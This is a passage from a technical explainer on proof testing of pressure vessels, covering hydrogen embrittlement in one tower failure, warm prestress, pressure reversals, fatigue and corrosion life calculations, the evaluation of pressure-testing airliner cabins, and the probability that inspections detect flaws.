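The steel had met its specification, and the wall had not thinned significantly near the fracture. The pressure put a stress of only 35 MPa along the length of the tower, less than a tenth of the steel's strength. To find out why such a low stress had broken the tower, McHenry and colleagues calculated how far the 800 mm crack would have opened at its tip once it had come through the wall, and got 0.064 mm. They then measured how far a crack in the steel could open before it ran, another way to express toughness. The lowest result was 0.17 mm, so by this calculation the tower should have leaked without breaking.

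The investigators first suspected the liquid inside the tower, but two specimens tested in an amine solution containing hydrogen sulphide showed no significant change. They then soaked other specimens for four to five days in an acid salt solution that drove hydrogen into the steel. These failed at openings of 0.064 to 0.096 mm, close to the calculated value for the tower. The agreement supports the conclusion that hydrogen had more than halved the steel's resistance to fracture, although it rests on a few specimens and an estimated crack length. According to *Analysis of the Catastrophic Rupture of a Pressure Vessel*, a NIST retrospective, the cause became clear only after the hydrogen tests and the fracture calculation, because the material had passed all the ordinary tests.

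The crack opening varies with the square of K, so it is roughly proportional to the crack's length. By these measurements, hydrogen reduced the critical crack length by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7. With the proof factor of 1.5 that ASME required at the time, the critical flaw in service is 2.25 times as long as the largest flaw that could survive the test. The embrittlement could have cancelled that margin even if no crack had grown.

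Cracks grew in the tower during service. The original pressure test could not have covered the welds that the owner added in 1974, and a test straight after the repair would have come before the service cracks formed. Yukawa, who wrote his guide for OSHA partly because of this accident, describes several kinds of service in which inspectors found cracks in 30 to 50 per cent of vessels.

A later test of the tower would have been more likely to expose the cracks, but it might still have overstated the safety margin. McHenry and colleagues think their first specimens seemed tough because the hydrogen had diffused out of the steel after the accident. Hydrogen could also diffuse out while a vessel stands empty before a test. The steel would then be tougher during the test than after the vessel returned to service and the steel took up hydrogen again.

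## What the test does to the vessel

In a proof test, the steel yields at crack tips and in some welds, while the rest of the wall stretches and springs back. This yielding can make it harder for a crack to start growing later, or it can leave the crack deeper and the surrounding steel less tough. The outcome depends largely on the temperature of the steel and how close the crack came to breaking the vessel during the test.

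### How warm prestress works

Suppose the example vessel contains a long lengthwise crack 20 mm deep, and testers fill it with warm water. At a pressure of 10.4 MPa, the stress intensity K at the crack tip is about 58 MPa√m. The warm steel has a toughness of 200 MPa√m, so the crack does not run. A strip of steel about 2 mm wide yields ahead of the tip, and the tip becomes rounded, which spreads the stress.

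When the testers release the pressure, the wall springs back, but the steel that yielded just ahead of the crack stays stretched. The surrounding steel squeezes it, leaving it in compression. If the steel then cools and becomes brittle, a new load has to overcome this compression before it can pull the crack tip open, so the crack runs at a higher load than it would have without the warm test.

The warm load also leaves fewer particles that can start a brittle fracture when the steel is later cold. In cold steel, a hard particle such as a carbide can break near the crack tip and send a tiny crack into the surrounding metal, and that crack may spread through the whole wall. In warm steel, particles also break or come loose, but the metal is tough enough to stop the tiny cracks, which open into harmless voids.

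Loading the steel warm and keeping the load on while it cools also keeps the peak stress at the crack tip lower than if the steel were loaded cold, because warm steel yields at a lower stress. Bolinder, Eriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Warm Pre-Stressing mechanisms*, a report for Sweden's radiation safety authority, conclude that this is the most beneficial of the mechanisms they modelled by computer.

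### Experiments on reactor steel

Bolinder and colleagues also broke 63 small bars of a reactor steel supplied by the French utility EDF. Each bar was 50 mm deep and 25 mm thick, with a crack or a fine slot halfway through it. They loaded some bars at room temperature to a K of 70 or 155 MPa√m, unloaded them, cooled them to −150 °C and bent them until they broke. To separate the effect of compression from the other effects of preloading, they heated some of these bars to 620 °C for four and a half hours before cooling them. In trial specimens, the heating removed about 94 per cent of the residual strain.

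The table shows their results for bars with sharp cracks, with seven bars in each group.

| Treatment before the cold test | Load at which half the bars would break |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0 kN |
| Preload to 70 MPa√m, then heating | 31.6 kN |
| Preload to 70 MPa√m | 34.5 kN |
| Preload to 155 MPa√m, then heating | 37.4 kN |
| Preload to 155 MPa√m | 51.8 kN |

The higher preload more than doubled the breaking load. Compression accounts for about half of that gain, compared with about a quarter of the gain from the lower preload. These shares are approximate because no group went through the furnace without a preload, so they include any effect of the heat on the steel.

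An examiner who did not know the bars' history then looked at 21 of the broken surfaces. The preload had changed where the fractures started, including in the heated bars. Bolinder and colleagues take this as evidence that the warm load had disabled particles near the crack tip.

Toughness varies so much between specimens that a few high results can be mistaken for an effect of warm prestress. Stonesifer, Rybicki and McCabe, in *Warm Prestress Modeling*, therefore planned ten repeats of each load sequence on A533-B, an American reactor steel. They loaded the steel to 192 MPa√m at 177 °C. After full unloading, its average apparent toughness was 65 per cent higher than that of untreated steel at −23 °C and 150 per cent higher at −95.5 °C. When they removed only a third of the load before cooling, the gain at −95.5 °C was 205 per cent.

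*State-of-the-Art of WPS in RPV PTS Analysis* (Zarazovskii, Pištora and colleagues, 2022) compiles 593 experiments. In 97.6 per cent of them, the preloaded steel was tougher than the median for untreated steel. If warm prestress had no effect, the figure would be about 50 per cent. The benefit remained after irradiation or artificial ageing, with 314 of 315 such specimens tougher than the median. But the irradiated specimens were not under load during irradiation, whereas a reactor vessel is under pressure for most of its life.

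Tests on small bars under a simple load do not prove that a vessel would behave the same way. The European project NESC VII therefore pulled large cross-shaped specimens in two directions at once, as pressure does to a vessel wall, and found that the benefit remained. Another European project, SMILE, applied a warm prestress sequence to a cylinder, which broke only when the researchers loaded it again.

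### When the benefit disappears

If a later load makes the steel yield over a larger zone than the warm load did, the crack behaves as if the warm load had never happened. Crack growth can also cancel the benefit. In the example vessel, the yielded strip is only about 2 mm wide, so a crack that deepens by more than that has a sharp tip in steel that the test did not affect. Fatigue cracks grow more slowly while crossing the strip, though.

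Loading the warm steel close to its toughness is itself risky, because the crack may start to tear. Zarazovskii and colleagues recommend taking no credit for warm prestress when K exceeds that toughness (200 MPa√m in their example). They also report that there is little research on how warm prestress combines with the residual stress in welds, where most defects are.

Engineers have long relied on the rule that a crack loaded while warm will not run during cooling as long as the load stays constant or falls. According to *Effects of Warm Pre-Stressing on the Transition Toughness Behavior* (1990), nobody had reported an exception in a cracked structure. Bolinder and colleagues cite tests published in 2010 in which specimens broke during cooling while the load was supposed to be constant. In other tests, specimens survived even though the load rose during cooling. The rule may still be sound,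 but its safety margin is unknown, and a small rise in pressure during cooling could start the crack running.

### How reactor codes use warm prestress

In some reactor accidents, cold water floods a hot vessel. The thermal stress loads any cracks at the inner surface while the steel is still fairly warm. The stress intensity K then usually falls as the whole wall cools. Reactor codes give credit for this warm load during the accident, but not for a proof test the vessel passed decades earlier.

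Engineers have also considered prestressing reactor vessels on purpose. A 1969 report by Yukawa evaluated periodic proof testing and warm prestressing for reactor vessels. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists it as the first report in its programme on thick steel.

Zarazovskii and colleagues compared national rules as they stood in 2022. German and Japanese rules assumed that a crack could not start while K was falling. The German rules also allowed for a higher toughness if K rose again. In the American method, a crack could start only if K was above the minimum toughness, was rising, and had reached a set multiple of its earlier peak. Hungary allowed credit only for accidents in which the pressure did not build up again. France had put a method into its code, but the regulator had not yet approved it. Sweden decided case by case, and Finland gave no numerical credit.

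The Czech rule gives a formula for the apparent toughness after a large drop in load:

K_f = √[K_Ic × (0.9K_max − K_min)] + K_min

K_f is the value of K at which the crack should run when the load returns. K_Ic is the ordinary toughness at the lower temperature, K_max is the peak of K under the warm load, and K_min is the value it then fell to. The factor of 0.9 is a safety margin. Engineers base such formulas on test results. Macdonald, Embley and colleagues, in *Analysis of Warm Prestress Data*, derived theirs from 119 specimens of vessel steel, none of which had the metal lining that covers the inside of many reactor vessels.

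For the example vessel with its 20 mm crack, K_max is 58 MPa√m and K_min is zero because the testers release all the pressure. If the cold steel has a toughness of 40 MPa√m, the formula gives a K_f of 46 MPa√m. K at the design pressure is 45 MPa√m, just below K_f, so the vessel would survive a cold start that would have broken it without the warm test.

By the same calculation, warm prestress from the test raises the crack depth needed to break the cold vessel at 8 MPa from 15.9 mm to about 22 mm. But a vessel with a crack up to 28 mm deep can survive the warm test, so a crack between 22 and 28 mm deep could still break it during a cold start.

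When an analysis gives credit for warm prestress, overestimating the warm load can make a vessel look safer than it is, because a higher estimate gives a higher K_f. This differs from normal practice, in which engineers overestimate the load in an accident to be safe.

### Residual stress away from cracks

A weld shrinks as it cools, and the plate around it resists, which leaves the weld in tension. A proof test can relieve some of this stress. Suppose a weld in the example vessel has a residual tension of 300 MPa and the steel yields at 400 MPa. The test would add 208 MPa, for a total of 508 MPa, but the weld yields and carries only about 400 MPa. When the pressure comes off, the stress drops by 208 MPa to 192 MPa. Service pressure then raises it to 352 MPa, whereas without the test it would have reached the yield strength.

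This matters most in brittle steel. In tough steel, the weld yields before the vessel fails, which evens out the residual stress anyway. Two British researchers, Formby and Griffiths, designed a series of tests on wide steel plates with this difference in mind, expecting residual stress to affect the failure load in cold plates but hardly at all in warm ones. *Effects of mechanical loading on residual stress and fracture* reanalyses 18 of those tests under British assessment rules that allow for stress relief under load.

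The vessel gains this benefit only if it survives the test, and the residual stress may help to break it during the test, as it did in the Wolverhampton ammonia converter.

A test can also create new tension, as it did in the upper wing plates of the F-111. Where the vessel bends under pressure, some of the metal is compressed instead of stretched. Suppose a spot in the example vessel would reach 500 MPa of compression if it didn't yield. Because the metal yields at 400 MPa, the compression stops there. Releasing the pressure then takes away 500 MPa of compression, which leaves 100 MPa of tension. Chell and colleagues describe a milder case, in which the test adds local compression to metal that is already compressed. The metal may then yield and lose some of the original compression that had been holding cracks closed.

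### Tearing and ageing

In tough steel, a deep crack may keep tearing slowly while the testers hold the pressure steady. In the tough version of the example vessel, cracks deeper than about 28 mm fail at 10.4 MPa. A crack 27 mm deep might tear to 27.9 mm during the hold, and the vessel would still pass. The 28 mm limit would remain correct, but the crack would have less distance left to grow than it had before the test.

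Yielding also uses up some of the steel's ability to stretch. Carbon and nitrogen atoms can then gather where the steel has yielded, especially if it is warm, making the steel harder and more brittle. This is called strain ageing, and it counteracts the benefit of warm prestress. After ageing at 288 °C, preloaded specimens of one reactor steel, A302-B, were 23 per cent less tough at −157 °C than preloaded specimens that had not been aged. Chell and colleagues add that nobody knew how repeated tearing under test loads affects toughness afterwards.

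Yielding of the whole wall is easier to control. In pipeline tests, the crew can plot the pressure against the volume of water pumped in. The plotted line bends when pipe begins to yield, because each extra litre then raises the pressure by less. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Hydrostatic Testing-1*, even a test that reaches the pipe's actual yield strength will permanently expand only a few pipes, and only slightly, if the crew stops in time. Stopping then does not protect a crack tip, which yields long before the plot visibly changes.

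### Pressure reversals

A crack that nearly breaks the vessel during a test can leave it weaker than before. If testers release the pressure and raise it again, the vessel may break at a lower pressure than it has already survived. Pipeline engineers call this a pressure reversal. The failure of the Cockenzie steam drum fits this definition, whether or not its crack had grown.

In the example vessel, a crack needs to tear only about 1 mm deeper to lower the failure pressure by 5 per cent. It grows from 28.1 to 29.2 mm in the tough version and from 9.4 to 10.4 mm in the brittle version. The failure pressure would have to drop by 23 per cent for the vessel to fail at its design pressure, because the test reached 1.3 times that pressure.

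PHMSA (2012) reports 76 failures from hook cracks, which are curved flaws beside the lengthwise seam of some welded pipes. Of these, 75 occurred in hydrostatic tests, and 74 of those were ruptures. A few pipes broke at stresses more than 5 per cent below what they had survived in the manufacturer's test, which lasted only 5 to 10 seconds. According to the report, a reversal of 5 per cent is fairly common for a flaw that barely survives that test.

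These figures do not show how often reversals happen in pipes generally, because they cover only pipes that failed. The length of the tests may also explain some of the difference, since a crack that survives ten seconds under load might not survive several hours. The remaining pipe in the group broke at 56.6 per cent of its specified yield strength, probably in service. According to the report, several large pressure loads had likely extended its crack and led to a reversal.

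In a separate report on how well hydrostatic tests work, PHMSA treats reversals as proof that a test can enlarge flaws too small to fail during it. To limit this damage, pipeline operators sometimes use a spike test, which briefly reaches a high pressure, then holds a lower pressure for longer to check for leaks. *Pressure-Testing Technical Challenges* asks whether a longer hold at either pressure would reduce reversals. This could let the worst cracks finish breaking, but it would also give slightly smaller cracks more time to tear.

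### One load cycle or several

Some testers load a part several times before they accept it, which makes no sense under deterministic analysis. In the tough version of the example vessel, the largest flaw that can survive is 28 mm deep after either one cycle or five, and the extra cycles may deepen any crack that is present.

Yet Rocketdyne's ductile parts did better in service after such tests, and Chell and colleagues suggested a statistical explanation. A hypothetical batch of 1,000 copies of the tough vessel shows how that explanation could work. Ten have a crack 26.5 mm deep, ten have a crack 22 mm deep, and the rest have none. In service, fatigue will deepen each crack by 6 mm, and a vessel breaks at its design pressure if its crack is deeper than 33 mm.

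Suppose that each test cycle tears the deeper cracks by 1 mm and the shallower ones by 0.1 mm. All the vessels survive one cycle, but the deeper cracks have reached 27.5 mm. They will grow to 33.5 mm in service, so ten vessels will break. If the testers apply five cycles, those ten vessels break in the second cycle, when their cracks pass 28 mm. The shallower cracks end the test at 22.5 mm and reach only 28.5 mm in service, so none of those vessels fails. The surviving cracks are slightly deeper than they would have been after one cycle, but the batch is much safer because the test has removed the worst vessels.

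The result reverses if the deeper cracks tear by only 0.2 mm per cycle. One cycle then leaves them 26.7 mm deep, and they grow to 32.7 mm in service without breaking the vessels. Five cycles leave them 27.5 mm deep, which is still too shallow to break the vessels in the test, but the extra tearing causes all ten to break in service.

Several cycles therefore help only if tearing speeds up sharply near the point of failure, so that the worst cracks break in the test while the others hardly grow. Whether the benefit outweighs the damage also depends on how many parts have cracks close to that point. If none do, the extra cycles remove no bad parts and can only add damage. In 1994, Chell and colleagues still listed the choice between one cycle and several as unresolved, and NASA was sponsoring a separate project to compare them.

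## Calculating the safe life and the date of the next test

Engineers calculate a vessel's safe life, the time it can run after its proof test, from the rate at which the largest surviving flaw would grow. They then divide this time by a margin to set the date by which the owner must test the vessel again or retire it.

### The growth law

Each time operators pressurise the vessel and let the pressure out, the stress intensity K at a crack tip rises and falls. The difference between its highest and lowest values is the stress intensity range, ΔK. In the early 1960s the American engineer Paul Paris found that the growth in each cycle follows a power law:

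da/dN = C(ΔK)^m

Here a is the crack depth and N is the number of cycles. C and m are constants for the material, which laboratories measure by loading cracked specimens repeatedly and tracking the crack. On logarithmic scales the results form an S-shaped curve, and the Paris law describes the straight middle part, as Norton (2018) explains in *Machine Design*. The crack does not grow below a threshold at the lower end of the curve, and its growth speeds up at the upper end as K approaches the toughness.

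For ordinary ferritic steels, Norton gives m = 3 and C = 6.9 × 10⁻¹². He labels the metric constants as millimetres per cycle, but this must be a misprint, and using it would make the calculated life 1,000 times too long. The values come from tests by Barsom, whose *Fatigue-Crack Propagation in Steels of Various Yield Strengths* gives C as 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in American units, which converts to 6.9 × 10⁻¹² metres per cycle with K in MPa√m.

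Barsom tested steels with yield strengths from about 250 to 1,300 MPa, in air at room temperature. He calls the law a conservative estimate, so it should overstate the growth in similar steel under the same conditions. He found that cracks grow faster than the law predicts once the crack tip opens by about 0.04 mm in each cycle. In the example vessel, with a toughness of 40 MPa√m, the tip would open by only about 0.02 mm just before the vessel broke, so the law should hold until then.

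### The life of the example vessel

The largest long crack that could survive a test at 1.3 times the design pressure is 9.4 mm deep. If operators then cycle the vessel between zero and 8 MPa, ΔK at that crack is about 31 MPa√m and the crack deepens by 0.20 micrometres per cycle. At the critical depth of 15.9 mm, ΔK is 40 and the rate is 0.44 micrometres per cycle. Because the rate keeps changing, the engineer has to integrate the growth law from the starting depth aᵢ to the critical depth a_c:

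N = [aᵢ^(1 − m/2) − a_c^(1 − m/2)] / [(m/2 − 1) × C × (YΔσ√π)^m]

Δσ is the stress range, here 160 MPa, and Y is 1.12. The result is about 21,500 cycles. After a test at 1.5 times the design pressure, the crack starts at 7.0 mm and the result is about 35,900 cycles.

When m is 3, the pressure drops to zero in every cycle and the toughness does not change, the formula reduces to

N = 2(f − 1) / [π × C × K_Ic × (YΔσ)²]

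where f is the proof factor and K_Ic is the toughness. The life is therefore proportional to the amount by which the proof factor exceeds 1. A test at the design pressure itself guarantees no life at all, since the vessel may be about to break when the test ends.

Most vessels that pass will last far longer than this. By the same calculation, a crack 1 mm deep would need about 214,000 cycles to become critical.

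Smaller pressure swings also do much less damage. If the pressure only falls to 4 MPa before rising again, ΔK is half as large and the crack grows an eighth as far in each cycle, which extends the life to about 172,000 cycles. This estimate is slightly too high, because a crack under a higher average stress tends to grow faster for the same ΔK.

The calculation also keeps Y constant. Using the flat-strip formula, in which Y rises as the crack deepens, reduces the life to about 10,000 cycles. The true life probably lies between 10,000 and 21,500 cycles. An engineer would need a formula for a crack in a cylinder to rely on a figure near the top of that range.

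A shorter crack lasts longer. With a constant Y of 0.71, a semicircular crack that just survived the test would last about 54,000 cycles. But a crack of intermediate shape can have the shortest life. Raju and colleagues calculated lives for cracks at the limit of what an eddy current inspection can find, from a long crack 0.5 mm deep and 5 mm long to a semicircular one 1.3 mm deep. The shortest life came from a crack between these two, with a depth about half of its half-length, so checking only the extremes would have overestimated the life.

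### The life factor

Engineers divide the calculated life by a life factor to allow for errors in the calculation. American standards for spacecraft pressure vessels require a calculated life of four times the service life, according to Raju and colleagues. Dividing the example vessel's 21,500 cycles by 4 leaves about 5,400, or 14.8 years at one cycle a day. After a test at 1.5 times the design pressure, the vessel could run for 24.6 years. At ten cycles a day, these limits would fall to about 1.5 and 2.5 years.

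The table shows how errors in the inputs change the result after a test at 1.3. Each row changes only the quantity named.

| Change | Calculated life | Years at one cycle a day, after dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,500 cycles | 14.8 |
| C is twice as large | 10,800 | 7.4 |
| Stress is 10% higher in both test and service | 17,800 | 12.2 |
| Stress is 10% higher in service only | 10,800 | 7.4 |
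| Toughness is 30 in both test and service | 28,700 | 19.7 |
| Toughness is 60 in both test and service | 14,400 | 9.8 |
| Toughness is 44 in the test, 40 in service | 13,100 | 8.9 |
| Toughness is 60 in the test, 40 in service | None | None |

An unexpected load from connected pipework shortens the safe life more than an error in the hoop stress that affects the test and service equally. If the stress is 10 per cent higher than calculated in both, the test also rules out smaller cracks, which makes up for part of the error. If it is 10 per cent higher only in service, as it can be with a pipework load, the life is halved.

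Tougher steel has a shorter guaranteed life because a vessel made from it can pass the test with a deeper crack, and deep cracks grow faster. With the same crack, though, the tougher vessel lasts longer. A vessel with a crack 9.4 mm deep would last about 45,000 cycles at a toughness of 60, roughly twice as long as at 40.

A life factor of 4 leaves no margin if C is twice the assumed value and the service stress is also 10 per cent higher than assumed, because the life then drops to about 5,400 cycles, which is the calculated life divided by 4. No life factor helps if the steel at the crack tip was 30 per cent tougher in the test than it is in service, because that difference cancels the proof factor.

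C also varies between steels. Barsom's tests on martensitic steels, hardened by rapid cooling, gave m = 2.25 and, in metric units, C = 1.35 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the same stresses and a toughness of 40, a vessel made of such steel would last about 15,800 cycles.

A designer can reverse the calculation to find the test pressure needed for a required life. To run the example vessel for 30 years at one cycle a day with a life factor of 4, the designer needs a calculated life of 43,800 cycles. The short formula then gives a proof factor of 1.61, or a test pressure of 12.9 MPa.

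### Growth that depends on time

Some cracks grow under steady pressure, so the engineer has to count hours or days instead of cycles. In stress corrosion, the growth rate depends on K, the fluid and the temperature.

A proof test can ensure that every crack left in the vessel has a K below the threshold at which stress corrosion starts. The largest crack that could survive the test had a K equal to the toughness at the test pressure, so at the working pressure its K is the toughness divided by the proof factor. To rule out growth, the proof factor has to exceed the toughness divided by the threshold. Guy and colleagues used this rule for the Viking tanks. With the rocket oxidiser nitrogen tetroxide, the threshold is 83 per cent of the toughness, so the minimum factor is 1.20. They multiplied it by a safety tolerance of 1.15, or 1.35 where a burst could hurt people, which gives 1.39 or 1.63.

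With methanol, whose threshold is much lower, the minimum factor would be 4.2. The Viking tanks were expected to burst at 1.5 to 2.1 times their working pressure, so none of them could have survived a test at that factor.

Engineers learned about these thresholds from failures. In early 1964, two Apollo propellant tanks held nitrogen tetroxide at their maximum working stress for 30 days without trouble, according to Johnson. In January 1965, a smaller tank of the same alloy failed a similar test at about the same stress. Jackson, Boyd and Staehle describe a tank that broke after 40 hours at about 41 °C and 620 MPa, which was probably the same failure. The alloy cracked in some grades of nitrogen tetroxide, although engineers had believed the two were compatible.

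Tiffany and Masters, in *Flaw Growth Characteristics of 6Al-4V Titanium Used in Apollo Spacecraft Pressure Vessels*, then measured thresholds in several propellants, methanol, Freon and distilled water. Small impurities can shift these thresholds. Guy and colleagues report that increasing the nitric oxide in nitrogen tetroxide from 0.32 to 0.63 per cent can raise the threshold by 8 per cent relative to the toughness. A safe life calculated for one batch of liquid may therefore be wrong for another.

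Fatigue can also deepen a crack until K reaches the corrosion threshold. Suppose the example vessel contains a fluid with a threshold of 35 MPa√m. K at the 9.4 mm crack is 31 MPa√m, so at first the crack grows only when the pressure cycles. After about 11,300 cycles, the crack is 12.1 mm deep and K reaches 35 MPa√m. From then on, the crack also grows whenever the vessel is at full pressure. A cautious engineer would end the safe life at that point, which is about half the fatigue life.

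If the crack is allowed to grow past the corrosion threshold, the engineer has to add the growth from fatigue and corrosion. AFGROW calculates this growth for a steel vessel with a 10 mm wall, which operators pressurise five times a day and keep at full pressure half the time. The toughness is 99 MPa√m and the corrosion threshold is 71 MPa√m. Below the threshold, a semicircular crack deepens by 3 to 4 micrometres a day from fatigue alone. Just above it, corrosion roughly doubles the rate. Shortly before the crack comes through the wall, it deepens by about 18 micrometres a day, with 60 per cent of that due to corrosion.

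The owner of this vessel wants to test it once a year. With a life factor of 2, a crack that survives the test must take at least two years to grow through the wall, so it can start no deeper than 5 mm. Without the factor, it could start as deep as 6.2 mm. The test must reach about 1.6 times the working pressure to rule out cracks deeper than 5 mm.

Fatigue and corrosion often affect each other, but adding the two rates assumes that they do not. Itatani, Asano and colleagues (2000) analysed tests on stainless steel in simulated reactor water and found that growth per cycle increases with the square root of the time the load takes to rise. If operators raise the pressure over 100 seconds instead of one, the crack grows ten times as far in that cycle. A value of C measured in air on a fast laboratory machine could therefore badly underestimate the growth in a vessel that fills slowly with hot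 water.

Creep also deepens cracks over time, and in ordinary vessel steel it matters above roughly 400 °C. The stress around the crack tip relaxes as the metal flows, so K no longer describes it well. Engineers instead use C*, which depends on how fast the metal near the tip is deforming. If a crack has 6.5 mm left to grow before it becomes critical and creep deepens it by 0.0001 mm per hour, it will get there in 65,000 hours, or 7.4 years, even if the pressure never changes. A rise in temperature can shorten that time greatly, so the engineer needs a record of the vessel's temperature as well as its running hours. A cold water test sets an upper limit on the crack's depth but does not reveal the tiny voids that creep leaves in the metal ahead of the crack.

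### Starting the count again

If the vessel survives a repeat proof test, its largest possible crack is again the largest one that could have survived the test, and the engineer can restart the calculation from that depth. Without another test, the assumed crack keeps growing in the calculation until the safe life ends.

In the example vessel, the 9.4 mm crack would be about 10.6 mm deep after 5,400 cycles. A vessel with this crack would break at about 9.8 MPa during the second test, before reaching the test pressure of 10.4 MPa. If the vessel survives 10.4 MPa, it has no long crack deeper than 9.4 mm, and the owner can run it for another 5,400 cycles. The test does not make the vessel stronger, but it shows that the worst case did not occur.

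This works only if the engineer still knows the toughness and the growth law. If the steel becomes more brittle in service and its toughness falls from 40 at the second test to 35 before the third, the critical flaw size shrinks, and the life after the second test drops from 21,500 to about 11,300 cycles. If the toughness falls to 31, almost no life remains. An engineer who assumes that the toughness stays at 40 can't rely on the third test to correct the mistake, because the vessel may break first.

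The old interval also no longer applies after a weld repair or a change of contents.

### Intervals in practice

Regulations mostly set test intervals in round numbers. Scuba cylinders need a hydrostatic test every five years in the United States and the European Union, every four years in South Africa and every year in Australia. Norway requires the first test three years after manufacture and further tests every two years. The cylinders work at similar pressures in all these countries, so a crack growth calculation cannot explain the differences.

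Fatigue is unlikely to be the main concern. Makers cycle three cylinders from each batch 10,000 times between zero and the test pressure, and the batch passes only if none leaks or breaks. A diver who filled a cylinder every day would put it through only about 1,800 cycles in five years. Corrosion and rough handling are harder to predict, which is why many countries also require inspectors to look inside the cylinder between pressure tests.

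In some older aluminium cylinders, made from alloy 6351, cracks in the neck can grow over time even while the cylinder stands full. About 50 of some 50 million have failed violently. Inspectors therefore check the neck threads of these cylinders with eddy currents, in addition to the pressure test.

Every ten years, operators of nuclear power stations in France repeat the hydrostatic test of each reactor's primary circuit at 1.2 times the design pressure. The primary circuit is the vessel and pipes that hold the hot pressurised water. A reactor goes through only a few full pressure cycles a year. At ten a year, even the example vessel would take more than 500 years to use up its 5,400 cycles, so pressure fatigue alone does not explain the ten-year interval. Temperature changes, corrosion and radiation also affect a reactor, and a fixed interval limits how long a wrong assumption about any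 of them can go unchecked.

### The proposal to test airliner cabins

On 28 April 1988, the upper fuselage of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 tore open in flight. Small fatigue cracks had grown from neighbouring rivet holes in a joint along the cabin and linked into one long crack. The failure prompted a proposal to proof-test ageing airliners by pressurising their cabins. The proposal was appealing because an aircraft would either pass or fail, and inspectors would not have to find hundreds of tiny cracks. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) evaluated it separately.

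*An Evaluation of the Pressure Proof Test Concept for Thin Sheet 2024-T3* (Dawicke, Poe and colleagues, 1990) describes the NASA work. The researchers tested flat panels of a common aircraft aluminium alloy, 1.3 to 1.8 mm thick and mostly about 30 cm wide. Some panels had one long crack in the middle, some had a row of ten holes with cracks on both sides, and some had ten riveted holes in an overlapping joint. After growing the cracks by fatigue, the researchers loaded many of the panels until they were close to breaking. They divided the stress reached by 1.33 to get the working stress, then cycled the panels between zero and the working stress until they failed.

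The overload made the remaining cracks grow more slowly. A fatigue crack leaves a strip of stretched metal along its faces, so the faces press together before the load has dropped to zero, an effect engineers call crack closure. The crack grows only while its faces are apart. A large overload stretches the metal at the tip further, and as the crack moves into this metal, its faces stay closed for more of each load cycle.

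At a working stress of about 80 MPa, panels with a single crack lasted 146 cycles on average after the overload, almost three times as long as panels that were not overloaded. They lasted longer even though the overload tore the crack, causing about 40 per cent of its total growth before failure. One panel tested with a proof factor of 1.5 lasted 604 cycles.

The interval between tests has to protect the aircraft with the worst crack that could have passed, so a longer average life does not guarantee a long interval. For a riveted joint with equal cracks at every hole, Dawicke and colleagues calculated a minimum life of 550 flights at a proof factor of 1.33 and 1,530 at 1.5. These figures include the slower crack growth after the overload. If the tests were 1,000 flights apart at a factor of 1.33, the fuselage could fail in flight between them.

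Even 550 may be too many. Two panels with nearly equal cracks at open holes lasted 372 and 501 cycles, less than half of what the model predicted, because the longest cracks linked up and the panels failed soon afterwards. Three riveted panels with similar cracks and loads lasted from 160 to 2,460 cycles, depending on how much the joint bent. The calculations also left out corrosion and used typical material properties. The researchers counted a panel as sound until it failed at normal cabin pressure, but the rules required an aircraft to withstand 1.1 times that pressure.

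Harris and Orringer (1991), in *Evaluation of the Concept of Pressure Proof Testing Fuselage Structures*, combined the two evaluations and applied a life factor of 2:

| Proof factor | Interval from NASA's results | Interval from the FAA's results |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 275 flights | 200 flights |
| 1.5 | 765 flights | 600 flights |

A third set of tests, by the consultancy Arthur D. Little, gave the same interval as NASA's at 1.33. An airliner making eight short flights a day would use up the FAA's 200 flights in 25 days.

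NASA and the FAA advised against the method. Testing at 1.5 times normal cabin pressure would allow longer intervals between tests, but the fuselage was designed to withstand only 1.33 times. Each test would also lengthen the cracks more than an ordinary flight does. Filling a cabin with water is impractical, so airlines would have had to use air. Pressurizing the cabin would not load every part of the fuselage as severely as flight does, and Dawicke and colleagues warned that critical cracks might develop in window frames or the rear pressure bulkhead.

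The US Air Force had used proof tests successfully on the F-111 and the B-52D bomber, but Harris and Orringer did not think those cases supported testing airliners. Cracks in the F-111's steel parts grow very differently from cracks in a thin aluminium skin. The B-52D's wings needed only one test, to keep the aircraft flying with limited loads and manoeuvres until the Air Force could replace the wing skins.

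The FAA's evaluation found that an eddy current inspection of the rivets about every 1,200 flights would be as safe as a proof test every 200 flights.

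## Choosing between proof testing and inspection

For ageing airliner cabins, inspection allowed six times as many flights between checks as a proof test did. A proof test can be the better choice for a brittle part, or for one with welds that an inspector can't reach. To choose between the two, an engineer needs to know both which flaws an inspector is likely to miss and which could survive the test.

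Inspectors can look for flaws in several ways without damaging the part. In ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and picks up echoes from cracks. In radiography, X-rays pass through the wall onto film or a digital detector, and a crack appears as a darker line because less metal blocks the rays. In dye penetrant inspection, a liquid dye seeps into cracks open to the surface and reveals them after the inspector wipes the part clean. In eddy current inspection, a coil induces electric currents near the surface, and a crack disturbs them.

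### Probability of detection

Every method misses some flaws. The probability of detection is the chance that an inspection finds a flaw of a given size. To measure it, researchers give inspectors specimens with known cracks and record each crack as a hit or a miss. Suppose a trial for the example vessel uses 80 cracks:

| Crack depth | Cracks in the trial | Found | Chance of detection on the fitted curve |
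|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 20 | 2 | 9% |
| 2 mm | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 4 mm | 20 | 18 | 91% |
| 8 mm | 20 | 20 | 99% |

The fitted curve reaches 90 per cent at about 4 mm, but the inspectors may have been lucky. An inspector with only a 72 per cent chance of finding each crack would still find at least 18 out of 20 about one time in twenty. Statisticians therefore calculate a second, lower curve that allows for the small number of cracks, and in this trial it reaches 90 per cent at about 6 mm. Engineers call this the 90/95 flaw size, because they can be 95 per cent confident that the inspection finds at least 90 per cent of flaws that large. They usually assume that a flaw of this size is still in the part, although inspectors sometimes miss larger ones.

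AFGROW's *POD Analysis* describes a second approach, demonstrating the probability of detection at a single crack size. In the usual NASA version, an inspector has to find all 29 of 29 similar cracks. An inspector who finds 90 per cent of such cracks would do this only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹), so success supports the 90/95 claim. After one miss, the inspector can still qualify by finding 45 out of 46. Even an inspector who finds 95 per cent of such cracks has only a 23 per cent chance of finding all 29.

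### Comparing the two for the example vessel

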